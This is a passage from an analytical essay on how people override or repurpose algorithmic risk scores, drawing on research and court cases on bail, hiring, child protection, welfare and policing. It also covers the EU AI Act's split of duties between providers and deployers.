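The first caseworker shares the designer's cutoff and can tell which 200 people are really at 10% risk. The second has only the software's information but cares less about the 200 people who live outside the town. This caseworker counts a missed case among them as no worse than a false alarm, which means a cutoff of 50% for them. The third shares the designer's cutoff and has a hunch that 200 of the people are safe, but the hunch is unrelated to their risk.

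| Reason for the overrides | Override rate | Events among the 200 overridden cases | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 67% | 20 | 110 |
| Different weights | 67% | 60 | 310 |
| Error | 67% | 60 | 310 |

An analyst can identify the first caseworker from the outcomes, because that caseworker's overridden cases went wrong much less often than the software predicted, but can't use the outcomes to tell the second from the third. The second caseworker's overrides all involve people outside the town, but someone who wrongly believed that those people were safer would override exactly the same cases. The analyst has to assume something about which facts the caseworker cares about before calling the pattern a preference or a mistake.

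Decisions that follow the recommendation are no easier to interpret, because people may comply only to avoid blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that someone shares the designer's values or lacks private information.

### Recruiters who overrode a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) used outcomes to study overrides at 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters saw the colour and were encouraged to use it, but could still hire whomever they preferred.

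The firms wanted people who would stay. The median hire spent the first weeks in paid training and left after 99 days. The colours predicted length of stay. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds, which implies averages of roughly 120, 108 and 90 days.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They couldn't see how long the green applicants who weren't hired would have stayed, so they compared recruiters who made many exceptions with recruiters who made few.

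Suppose greens stay 120 days on average and yellows stay 108. Two recruiters each hire 10 greens and make exceptions for 10 yellows. One chooses yellows who interview well, and they stay 130 days, so the average for all 20 hires is 125 days. The other chooses yellows who share her hobbies, and they stay the usual 108 days, so her average is 114. Recruiters who make more exceptions should therefore have hires who stay longer if the exceptions come mostly from good information, and hires who leave sooner if they come mostly from bias or poor judgement.

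In data covering 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires made after the test was introduced, recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for applicants' test scores. An early draft by Hoffman and colleagues concluded that recruiters made exceptions "because they are biased, not because they are better informed". By 2017 they had weakened this to the claim that recruiters are often biased or mistaken and don't act only on superior information. The weaker claim is the right one, since a biased recruiter and a mistaken one can produce the same results.

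A recruiter might also accept shorter stays in return for faster workers, and that deliberate choice would look like a mistake if hires were judged only on how long they stayed. Hoffman and colleagues had data on hourly output for roughly a quarter of hires, and found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people. Recruiters were therefore unlikely to be trading longer stays for speed, at least in some of the firms. But a recruiter who wanted to give a chance to people with patchy work histories would still appear to be making mistakes.

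The data have two further weaknesses. They don't include job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants all turned down her offers appears to have made exceptions. And if a recruiter makes exceptions because her green applicants happen to be weak that month, her hires may be worse than usual for reasons unrelated to her judgement. Hoffman and colleagues ran extra comparisons to limit both problems, but a trial in which only some recruiters, chosen at random, had discretion would address them more directly.

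### Outcomes that nobody sees

The firms at least knew how long each person they hired had stayed. Bail records, like those from Dane County, lack outcomes for the people judges detained. If researchers counted failures only among the people released, a judge who detained almost everyone would have very few failures and would look like an excellent forecaster.

Differences between judges can fill part of this gap when chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, checked that this held in New York for judges who sat in the same courtroom, on the same shift and day of the week, in the same month. Such judges see similar defendants, so we can learn something about the people a strict judge detains from what happens to the people a lenient judge releases.

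Suppose lenient judges release 90% of defendants with a certain kind of record, and 18% of all these defendants are released and then miss court. If the judges had released everyone, between 18% and 28% would have missed court, depending on what the detained 10% would have done. The same range applies to strict judges, because they see the same mix of people. Suppose the strict judges release 70%, and 10% of all their defendants are released and then miss court. Then another 8% to 18% of their defendants were detained but would have missed court if released. That is between 27% and 60% of the people they detained. Without the lenient judges for comparison, that share could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

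*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the same kind of assignment to estimate the average misconduct risk of white and Black defendants in New York. It attributes two thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of release decisions. The measure includes disparate impact from any source, so it can't show whether judges gave less weight to Black defendants' liberty or overestimated their risk.

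Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges' overrides of an algorithm. Their data come from one US city and start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

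Random overrides do harm. Suppose an algorithm would release 800 of 1,000 defendants and detain 200, and that 15% of the first group and 35% of the second would commit misconduct if released. The algorithm's decisions would lead to 120 cases of misconduct. Now suppose a judge overrides 100 of those decisions, detaining 50 of the 800 and releasing 50 of the 200, so she still detains 200 people. If she picks them at random, she prevents 7.5 cases on average and adds 17.5, so the total rises to 130. A better-informed judge might make the same number of each kind of override but detain 50 people with a 40% risk and release 50 with a 10% risk. She prevents 20 cases and adds 5, so the total falls to 105.

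A judge whose overrides look random may be guessing, or she may be choosing carefully for reasons unrelated to misconduct, such as whether a defendant looks after an elderly parent. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the better judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. Overreaction is an error, so it is less likely that different values explain all of the weaker judges' results. Because judges vary, a trial with a single judge, like the one in Dane County, is a poor guide to how other judges would use a score.

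### Could any weights justify the decisions?

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) developed a way to distinguish different weights from error, even when the judge has unrecorded private information. The method is to search for a combination of weights and private information that would make all of the judge's decisions sensible. If none exists, Rambachan concludes that the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

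Say a judge applies one cutoff, *c*, to all defendants of the same race and age. Whatever else she knows about them, she releases only people whose risk seems to her to be *c* or lower, and detains only people whose risk seems to be *c* or higher. If her beliefs are right on average, the same must hold for the groups she releases and detains. The analyst sorts the defendants into ten groups by predicted risk and checks whether

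highest failure rate among released defendants in any group ≤ *c* ≤ lowest failure rate among detained defendants in any group.

Nobody knows the rates for detained defendants, so Rambachan gives the judge the benefit of the doubt by using, for each group, the highest rate that the comparison with lenient judges allows.

For instance, if the figure on the left is 25% and the one on the right is 40%, any cutoff between them fits, so the judge's effective values could make a missed court date anywhere from 1.5 to 3 times as bad as a needless detention. Suppose another judge releases some people in the riskiest group, and 45% of them miss court. She also detains some people in the safest group, at most 30% of whom would have missed court. Her cutoff would have to be at least 45% and at most 30%, which is impossible. She could have had fewer missed court dates without detaining more people if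 she had detained some of those she released from the riskiest group and released the same number of those she detained from the safest group.

Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 New York judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, about 243,000 cases in total. They repeated it with different assumptions about which facts might change a judge's weights. The last column corrects for testing many judges, some of whom will fail by chance.

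| Facts that may change a judge's weights | Judges who failed, before correction | Judges who failed, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

Rambachan (2024), the published version of the 2022 paper, reports that at least 20% of judges, or five people in this sample, make systematic mistakes. Allowing more facts to matter should make decisions easier to justify, so the higher numbers in the last row are surprising. The separate risk predictions built for different versions of the test may explain them.

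The clearest failures all involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest groups. For everyone in between, some set of weights could justify each judge's decisions. The judges who failed seem to have treated very low-risk and very high-risk defendants too similarly. Rambachan estimates that an algorithm would do at least as well as these judges if it decided only the cases at the extremes. Replacing the judges completely could make results better or worse, depending on how society weighs needless detention against missed court dates.

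The share of judges who fail the test also depends on what the analyst assumes they were trying to predict. When Rambachan and Ludwig assumed judges were trying to predict whether a defendant would either miss a court date or be arrested again, at least 64% of the judges failed. New York law at the time told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so some may not have been trying to predict arrests. When the researchers allowed judges to weigh missed court dates, nonviolent arrests and violent arrests separately, the share fell back to 20%.

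As with the Virginia judges' leniency, an aim that the analyst leaves out can look like a mistake. The judge with the impossible cutoff would be consistent if she used a cutoff of 50% for parents of young children and 25% for everyone else, and if the high-risk people she released were such parents and the low-risk people she detained were not. The court data don't record who has children. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this problem, using marriage as their example. Missing data on marriage would threaten their conclusions if married defendants were more likely to miss court and the judge also thought detaining them did more harm, or if the reverse were true on both counts.

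Letting every recorded fact change a judge's weights would avoid the problem but make the test useless. Rambachan proves that, whatever the judge decided, some set of weights would then justify it, provided that the missing outcomes leave room for useful private information. The test also fails if the missing outcomes could take any value, because the judge might have foreseen every one of them.

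An analyst therefore has to choose which facts may affect the weights. Rambachan suggests relying on earlier research or on legal and social rules about what ought to count, and reporting how the results change under different choices. If the analyst relies on the law and a judge deliberately gives weight to a fact the law excludes, the test may record the judge's choice as a failure to predict.

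### The weights implied by a cash-transfer programme

Rambachan's test gives a range for a cutoff. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) estimates how much a policy favours some kinds of people over others when it ranks them for a benefit. In the paper's model, a household's priority depends on its gain from the benefit multiplied by the weight the policy gives to that household. If two households have the same priority but one would gain twice as much, the policy must give that one half the weight it gives the other.

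The method was tested on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, on condition that their members regularly attended school or visited the doctor. Officials ranked households with a poverty score based on facts such as income, occupation and housing materials.

The researchers first used a machine-learning method to estimate the programme's effects on consumption, children's health and school attendance for different kinds of households. They could do this because officials had introduced the programme at random across 506 villages, with 320 joining in 1998 and the other 186 in 2000. They then searched for the weights that would come closest to reproducing the official ranking of 6,642 households with children. They treated any remaining mismatch as random error.

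Indigenous households ranked 47% higher than otherwise similar households, but this does not show that the policy favoured them, because they also gained much more from the programme. After accounting for these larger gains, Björkegren and colleagues found that the ranking implied a weight for indigenous households 11.7% lower than for others, a difference about three standard errors from zero. If the policy had weighted all households equally, indigenous households would have had about four times the priority of similar households.

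This could have happened without any official wanting it. The score was designed to find poor households, not the households that would gain most. The researchers point out that officials who saw the 11.7% figure could change the policy to match their intentions. The government adopted a new score in 2003, for other reasons, and the weight it implied for indigenous households was indistinguishable from the weight for others.

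The results depend on how the researchers measured gains. They used a logarithmic scale for consumption, so a 10% increase counts equally for a poor household and a richer one, even though it means fewer pesos for the poor one. Any benefit they left out counts as zero. Some of the weights are also very uncertain. The best estimate of the programme's weight on health implied that a child's sick day was a good thing, although the margin of error was wide enough to include a small negative value.

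This method would be harder to apply to a caseworker with private information. PROGRESA ranked households with a formula, and community meetings changed the status of only a few. A caseworker who knew which families would benefit most from the money might put them ahead of families with larger estimated gains, and the method would attribute those choices to favouritism or random error. Rambachan's test allows for any private information but limits which facts can affect the weights. Björkegren and colleagues let the weights depend on several facts at once, but they assume that nobody has information about who will gain beyond what is in the data.

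### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County gave researchers another way to look for private information. The county's child-protection hotline sometimes displayed the wrong risk score, but the workers who took the calls could still look up the facts behind it. If they had relied only on the displayed score, their decisions would have reflected its errors.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, extends their 2020 study of the fault. From August 2016, the workers saw a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If a child scored 18 or more for the risk of placement outside the home, the software added a flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The paper compares about 12,700 reports from before the change with about 10,900 from after it, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.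 The share investigated rose from 65% to 77% among reports that met the standard for a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

The main fault was that database queries sometimes returned zeros for families with a history with public services. The researchers compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Among reports that should have been flagged, workers investigated about the same share whether or not the flag appeared. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than for similar reports with the same correct score and no error. After an investigation, these families were also more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened.

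This is good evidence that the workers didn't simply follow the score on the screen. They probably also used what the caller had told them and what they found in the county's records. But the errors weren't random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from the details of a case whether its score would be wrong, so the affected families may have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score. Most of the errors were also small, with only about 10% of cases off by more than five points.

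Workers may have done less well when a flag appeared by mistake. They investigated more of these reports, and the families were less likely to need services afterwards. Needing a supervisor's approval may have led workers to investigate against their own judgement. But there were only 41 such reports, so the pattern could be due to chance.

Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues of errors people made when preparing sentencing recommendations for judges in Maryland. When a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too short, judges tended to become more lenient, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too long. Judges who only wanted to correct errors would have resisted both kinds. A preference for leniency could explain the difference, but so could private information that more often favoured the defendant.

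The outcomes in Allegheny County are less independent than they seem, and a weaker check than the hospital records in the Colorado trial, because the county's own staff decide which families receive services. They decide this only for families they have investigated, so nobody knows how many of the others needed help. If hotline workers and investigators share the same priorities, or the same misconceptions, the investigators' decisions will appear to confirm the hotline workers' choices.

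The overrides also affected the racial gap in investigation rates. Before the county introduced the score, workers investigated 68% of reports involving a Black child and 59% of other reports. Afterwards the figures were 62% and 53%, so the gap was 9 percentage points in both periods. If the county had investigated only the reports with the highest displayed scores, at the same overall rate, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

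Fogliato and colleagues found that, even among reports with the same score and the same kinds of allegation, workers were more likely to investigate if a Black child was involved. They found no sign that workers followed the score more closely for one group than for the other, and they attribute the smaller gap to other things that workers took into account. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that workers put more weight on racial equality than was built into the score. If callers' allegations differed less by race than families' records did, workers who gave no thought to racial equality could have narrowed the gap just by paying attention to the call.

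## Case reports and legal rulings on outputs used for another purpose

The hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode a score, but nobody disputed its purpose. In other cases, people have used scores for purposes their designers did not plan, or have gone to court over what a score was for. The planning documents, interviews and judgments from these cases often record what each party intended the output to be used for, which a log of scores and decisions does not include.

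One well-documented case is enough to show that an output can be used for another purpose. It isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, because cases usually become known when someone sues, complains or investigates. A police force that used its risk scores as planned would rarely make the news. Slides from a National Academies event describe predictive policing aimed at individuals, the practice behind the best-known police example, as apparently rare.

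### Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model that produced it. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation for the American research institute RAND, describes the pilot's aim as directing limited resources to people who might become victims or perpetrators. Fortune (2016) reported that social workers were originally supposed to reach these people before they got caught up in violence.

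The first version of the model predicted who would be killed. For each person, it counted how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims, and how many people arrested with those co-arrestees had. Headquarters staff then revised the list using police intelligence and left off some people with high scores.

Headquarters encouraged commanders to use its existing gang programmes where possible but gave no specific instructions, so they had wide discretion over what to do next. In seven of the 22 districts, commanders assigned officers to seek out the people on the list. In ten, officers were to contact people on the list if they noticed them, and the other five districts combined the two approaches. Only one district sent a commander and a non-profit representative to visit people as part of a formal programme. The researchers also observed 48 presentations at the department's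 performance meetings, and more than two thirds never mentioned the list. The advice senior officers did give included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer.

Saunders and her colleagues estimated the list's effect by comparing the people on it with former arrestees who had similar records and scores but were not on it. The ranges below are based on the standard errors they report.

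| Outcome over the following year | Odds for people on the list, relative to similar people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Police filed a contact card | 1.48 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Arrest for any offence | 1.22 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.6 to 3.9 |
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Victim of murder | 1.04 | 0.3 to 3.8 |

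The list did not detectably protect anyone. The people on it had more contact with the police, and their odds of arrest for a shooting were nearly triple those of the matched group. That estimate is based on only nine arrests, compared with five in the matched group. Arrest for a shooting was also one of five gun-violence outcomes the researchers tested, and a simple correction for testing five would raise its *p*-value from about 0.014 to about 0.07.

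The extra contact with police explained almost none of the difference in shooting arrests. The department's explanation to Saunders and colleagues was that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If so, they were using a list of likely victims to investigate shootings.

But headquarters staff had used intelligence to decide which high scorers to include. If they favoured people they suspected of violence, those people might have had more shooting arrests even without the list. The researchers could match people on their records, but not on what the police privately suspected. A third possibility is that the list somehow provoked more shootings. The researchers found no sign of this, but they knew the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests, and four of those five shootings happened after the list came out.

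The evidence that police used the list to find suspects therefore comes mainly from the police themselves, and the arrest figures add only modest support. Later reporting also supports this. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the scores appeared in arrest records and that police used them to choose targets for raids. The department also continued a programme that sent police and outreach workers to meet people at risk, so a use close to the original one continued alongside the new one.

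The cutoff rule shows why the change of use matters. Three of the 426 people on the list (0.7%) were killed in the following year. Acting on everyone at that level of risk makes sense only if missing a future victim is at least 141 times as bad as acting needlessly. That ratio may be reasonable for a friendly visit, but a needless arrest does the person far more harm. The list also did not separate people in danger from dangerous people. Saunders and her colleagues found that this caused problems for officers, since the two groups presumably need different responses.

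District commanders and officers ended up deciding what the list was for because headquarters had left the response open. Some of headquarters' own advice favoured detention. Fortune's account, in which a plan for social work became a "most-wanted" list, overstates how settled the original purpose was.

The Chicago Police Department eventually scored 313,513 people. The department received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop this predictive risk model and its successor, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Former Predictive Risk Models* (2020). It ended the programme on 1 November 2019. Community Resource Hub's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* lists the inspector general's concerns, which included unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and weak control over who could see the results. The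 inspector general also warned that people may have suffered consequences for arrests that never led to a conviction.

### COMPAS at a sentencing hearing

In Chicago, the police department that commissioned the scores also found new uses for them. The American company Northpointe developed COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, for corrections officials deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, but another institution came to use it. Saunders and her colleagues note a general warning from researchers that correctional risk tools were designed to help institutions manage resources, not to target individuals.

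In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on all three measures, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

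In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS risk scores at his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret and he could not check how it had produced the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores for some purposes, such as finding low-risk offenders who could avoid prison or setting the terms of probation, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also required sentencing reports that include the scores to carry a written warning about the tool's limits, including that its developers had not designed it for sentencing.

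The original purpose affects what a judge can learn from the output. COMPAS ranks people against a comparison group. If a prison has 50 places on a treatment programme, a good ranking is enough to fill them with the people at highest risk. A judge deciding whether someone's risk justifies years in prison needs a probability, which a high rank doesn't provide. In Loomis's case, the comparison group was a national sample, and nobody had finished checking how well the tool worked for people in Wisconsin.

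A label such as "high risk" also depends on a cutoff that somebody chose. Suppose a probation office calls everyone above 20% "high risk" because supervision appointments are cheap, while a judge's own cutoff for prison is 50%. If the judge sees only the label and treats it as a reason for prison, some people at 30% will go to prison even though they fall below the judge's cutoff.

The ruling let sentencing judges keep using a tool made for someone else, but tried to limit how they used it. Those limits are hard to enforce because nobody can rerun a hearing without the score to see whether the sentence would change. The trial judge in Loomis's case later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that other factors supported it. The judge may have been right, but people may misjudge how much a score influences them, as Green and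 Chen's participants seem to have done.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on when a company that produces a score is itself making a decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends it to banks.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, reproduces the Court of Justice's reasoning that Article 22 applies if three conditions hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

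SCHUFA produced its score by automated processing, but a bank made the final choice about the loan. The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score. It also considered the referring German court's finding that a bank almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

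The court worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the bank could say its decision was not automated. The applicant would also have trouble getting an explanation. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

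Under this ruling, such a score is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or produced with the person's consent. The Court of Justice left it to the German court to decide whether German law met these conditions, and the German court seriously doubted that it did.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank has the formal authority to lend, but SCHUFA may have much of the real authority. The ruling also means that SCHUFA's legal position can depend on how its customers behave. The same calculation could count as a decision if a bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, but not if the bank treats the score as a minor consideration.

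If a bank's decisions usually agree with a score, that is only indirect evidence that the bank relies heavily on it. If a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score changed five decisions if the bank would have refused 90 of them based on its own records alone, but 55 if it would have refused only 40. Measuring the score's effect therefore requires knowing what the bank would have done without it. The Swiss job-centre trial allowed this kind of comparison because some caseworkers had no access to the forecasts, but courts rarely have one.

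### Austria's job-seeker scoring

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing AMAS, a scoring system for jobseekers, in 2016. AMAS estimated each person's chance of being employed for a certain number of days within a certain period, using facts such as age, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties and previous work. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. Tschiatschek and colleagues had this system in mind when they modelled caps on overrides.

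The system was officially meant to help advisers assess jobseekers' prospects. Advisers were to use the result to start a conversation with the jobseeker, and then agree on a plan together. But the groups were also a way to ration help. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann write that the AMS planned to allocate its resources based on these groups, and a speaker in the Austrian Parliament presented the system as both support for staff and a way to use funds efficiently.

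PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the AMS concentrated on placing people with high prospects quickly, and offered people with medium prospects intensive support from its full range of services. People with low prospects could still use 90% to 95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training. An adviser who moved someone from "low" to "medium" could therefore give them access to training that the system's grouping would have ruled out.

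Advisers often had private information that could justify such a change. AMAS took no account of motivation, addiction, debt or housing. It also graded education on only three levels, the highest being a high school diploma, so it apparently could not distinguish a recent high school graduate from someone with a doctorate.

A pilot began in late 2018, and Austria's public employment service (AMS) planned to make the system compulsory for advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the country's data protection authority banned the system from that date unless the AMS could show a suitable legal basis. The courts then disagreed about how much the advisers' final say mattered.

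| Date | Who ruled | Result | View of the advisers' final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | Banned AMAS from January 2021 | Only internal guidelines protected it, and some advisers might simply accept the score |
| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban | Advisers made the decision, so it was not automated |
| December 2023 | Verwaltungsgerichtshof | Set aside the 2020 judgment | The score could still be decisive |
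| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban again | Advisers played a substantive part |

The authority had argued that advisers with too little time for each jobseeker might routinely accept the score. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court treated this as a question of whether staff followed the rules, which it considered separate from whether the system was lawful. The court relied on guidelines and training that told advisers to make up their own minds.

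The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA ruling and issued its own judgment two weeks later. It agreed with the lower court that Austrian employment law described the agency's task and the permitted data clearly enough for ordinary processing. But it held that an adviser's final say did not by itself take the system outside Article 22, because a bank had also had the final say in SCHUFA's case. Training and guidelines might show that advisers considered other things, but the score could still largely determine a person's group. The lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much it counted, so it had to hear the case again. If the score proved decisive, the employment law had no provision authorising its use.

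In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that the score was not decisive. According to PPC Land, the court noted that advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first, could see an explanation of the score, and had authority to change the result. The software could not undo their changes. Each regional office had someone who could check whether a score was plausible, and an ombudsman handled complaints. The agency also monitored how often advisers made changes, so that managers could step in if someone accepted every score. The Vienna model's designer has the opposite worry, that there will be too many overrides.

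Most of these reasons concern how the AMS organised the work. These arrangements let advisers judge independently, but are weaker evidence that advisers did so. The court also said there was no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. A comparison with similar jobseekers whose advisers saw no score would have been more convincing.

The case ended with little practical effect. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, although the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. It also says the ruling supports continued use of the tool, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had been required to delete all the data and that the project was over. The legal test remains in use, and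 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) restated it in a credit-scoring case.

### Poland, where clerks rarely changed the result

Poland used a similar system from 2014 to 2019. Clerks at job centres interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and the software sorted the person into one of three profiles. GISWatch reports that each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, and that the profile determined what help the person could apply for. The questions sounded open but had preset answers. According to HIIG, there were 22 for a question about the main obstacle to returning to work. The software put about 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

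Clerks could change a profile they thought was wrong, a power like the one the Austrian court relied on. They used it in fewer than one case in a hundred, so the software determined the profile in almost every case.

Clerks who left profiles unchanged did not necessarily agree with the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Some clerks may have left profiles alone to save time or avoid blame. The count of overrides could also miss some of the clerks' influence, because a clerk could change a profile without overriding it by choosing a different preset answer during the interview.

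The people who wrote the scoring rules gained control at the expense of clerks and the legislature. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that Polish law previously defined which groups could use employment services. The new system moved the selection criteria into an algorithm devised by unknown experts, and officials kept its rules secret. The government presented this as a technical improvement, which made the change in people's rights harder to see. AlgorithmWatch reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

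The Chicago commanders received a list with few instructions and decided for themselves what to do with it, whereas the Polish clerks received a result that fixed the available help, so their discretion made little difference. If the Polish legislature is the designer, control had already passed to the experts who wrote the rules by the time any clerk saw a score.

The government withdrew the system in 2019 over a narrower legal question. The country's Human Rights Commissioner had asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the system, mainly on the ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data it could use, and the Tribunal found a violation. Austria's data protection authority had made a related argument about the lack of a specific law, but that argument failed because the employment statute already listed the kinds of data that the AMS could process.

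### How the EU's AI Act divides responsibility

The outcome of the GDPR cases depended on how strongly a recipient relied on a score. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the system's purpose also matters. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it. These roles roughly match the designer and the second decision maker, except that a deployer is often an organisation whose staff make the individual decisions.

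Under the EU AI Act, a system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. It helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk. The Act lists many systems for recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing and the courts as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. It requires only that someone be able to intervene. Xu reads it more broadly, as a duty always to delegate.

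Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employment agency that bought a system like AMAS would therefore depend on its supplier for a usable override function, but would have to give its own advisers the training and authority to use it.

Article 25 covers changes of purpose. Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot for drafting letters and answering questions, and a customer starts using it to rank job applicants. If that change makes the system high-risk, the customer legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original company must normally cooperate and supply the necessary information, but it does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

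A developer can therefore use a narrow statement of purpose to limit its legal responsibility. The statement doesn't prevent the customer from ranking applicants or give the developer a say in whom the customer hires. Article 25 makes the customer responsible for the new use, which may discourage it, but the customer could still decide that the benefits are worth the extra duties.

A case like COMPAS would be harder to classify under the Act. Article 25's rule on changed purposes covers systems that become high-risk because of the change, but a tool for predicting reoffending would probably be high-risk already. A court that used it at sentencing might become its provider if the new use counted as a "substantial modification", a term that covers some changes to a system's intended purpose. Whether it counted could be disputed if the court had not changed the software. The court might instead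 have broken its duty under Article 26 to follow the tool's instructions.

The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, and some until August 2028. Their effect will depend largely on how clearly providers describe the intended use. If a provider's instructions explained how to read a risk score but were as vague as Chicago's about what to do next, a deployer could follow them and still use the score for something the provider had never considered.

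## When a transfer of control is acceptable and when it is harmful

Judges in Virginia were lenient towards young defendants despite their higher risk scores, and police in Chicago apparently looked for suspects on a list of likely victims. Both groups used an output in a way its designer hadn't planned. Many people would defend the judges and object to the police, so they must be applying some standard other than obedience to the designer.

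### The case for discretion

Models and written rules leave out facts that matter. Austria's score for jobseekers, for instance, did not include debt or housing, but an adviser who learned that a client was about to lose their home could take that into account. In a speech on public services, the British judge Lord Sales (2025) said that one risk of automating government is that it becomes less responsive to individual circumstances.

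Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines the argument that officials should judge each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can provide it. A predictive model can't, even with complete data, because it works by generalising from earlier cases.

Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* applies a similar argument to criminal punishment. It relies on a theory of punishment that says the state may never punish people more than they deserve. On that theory, a longer sentence based on a prediction would be wrong even if the prediction was accurate and equally accurate for every group.

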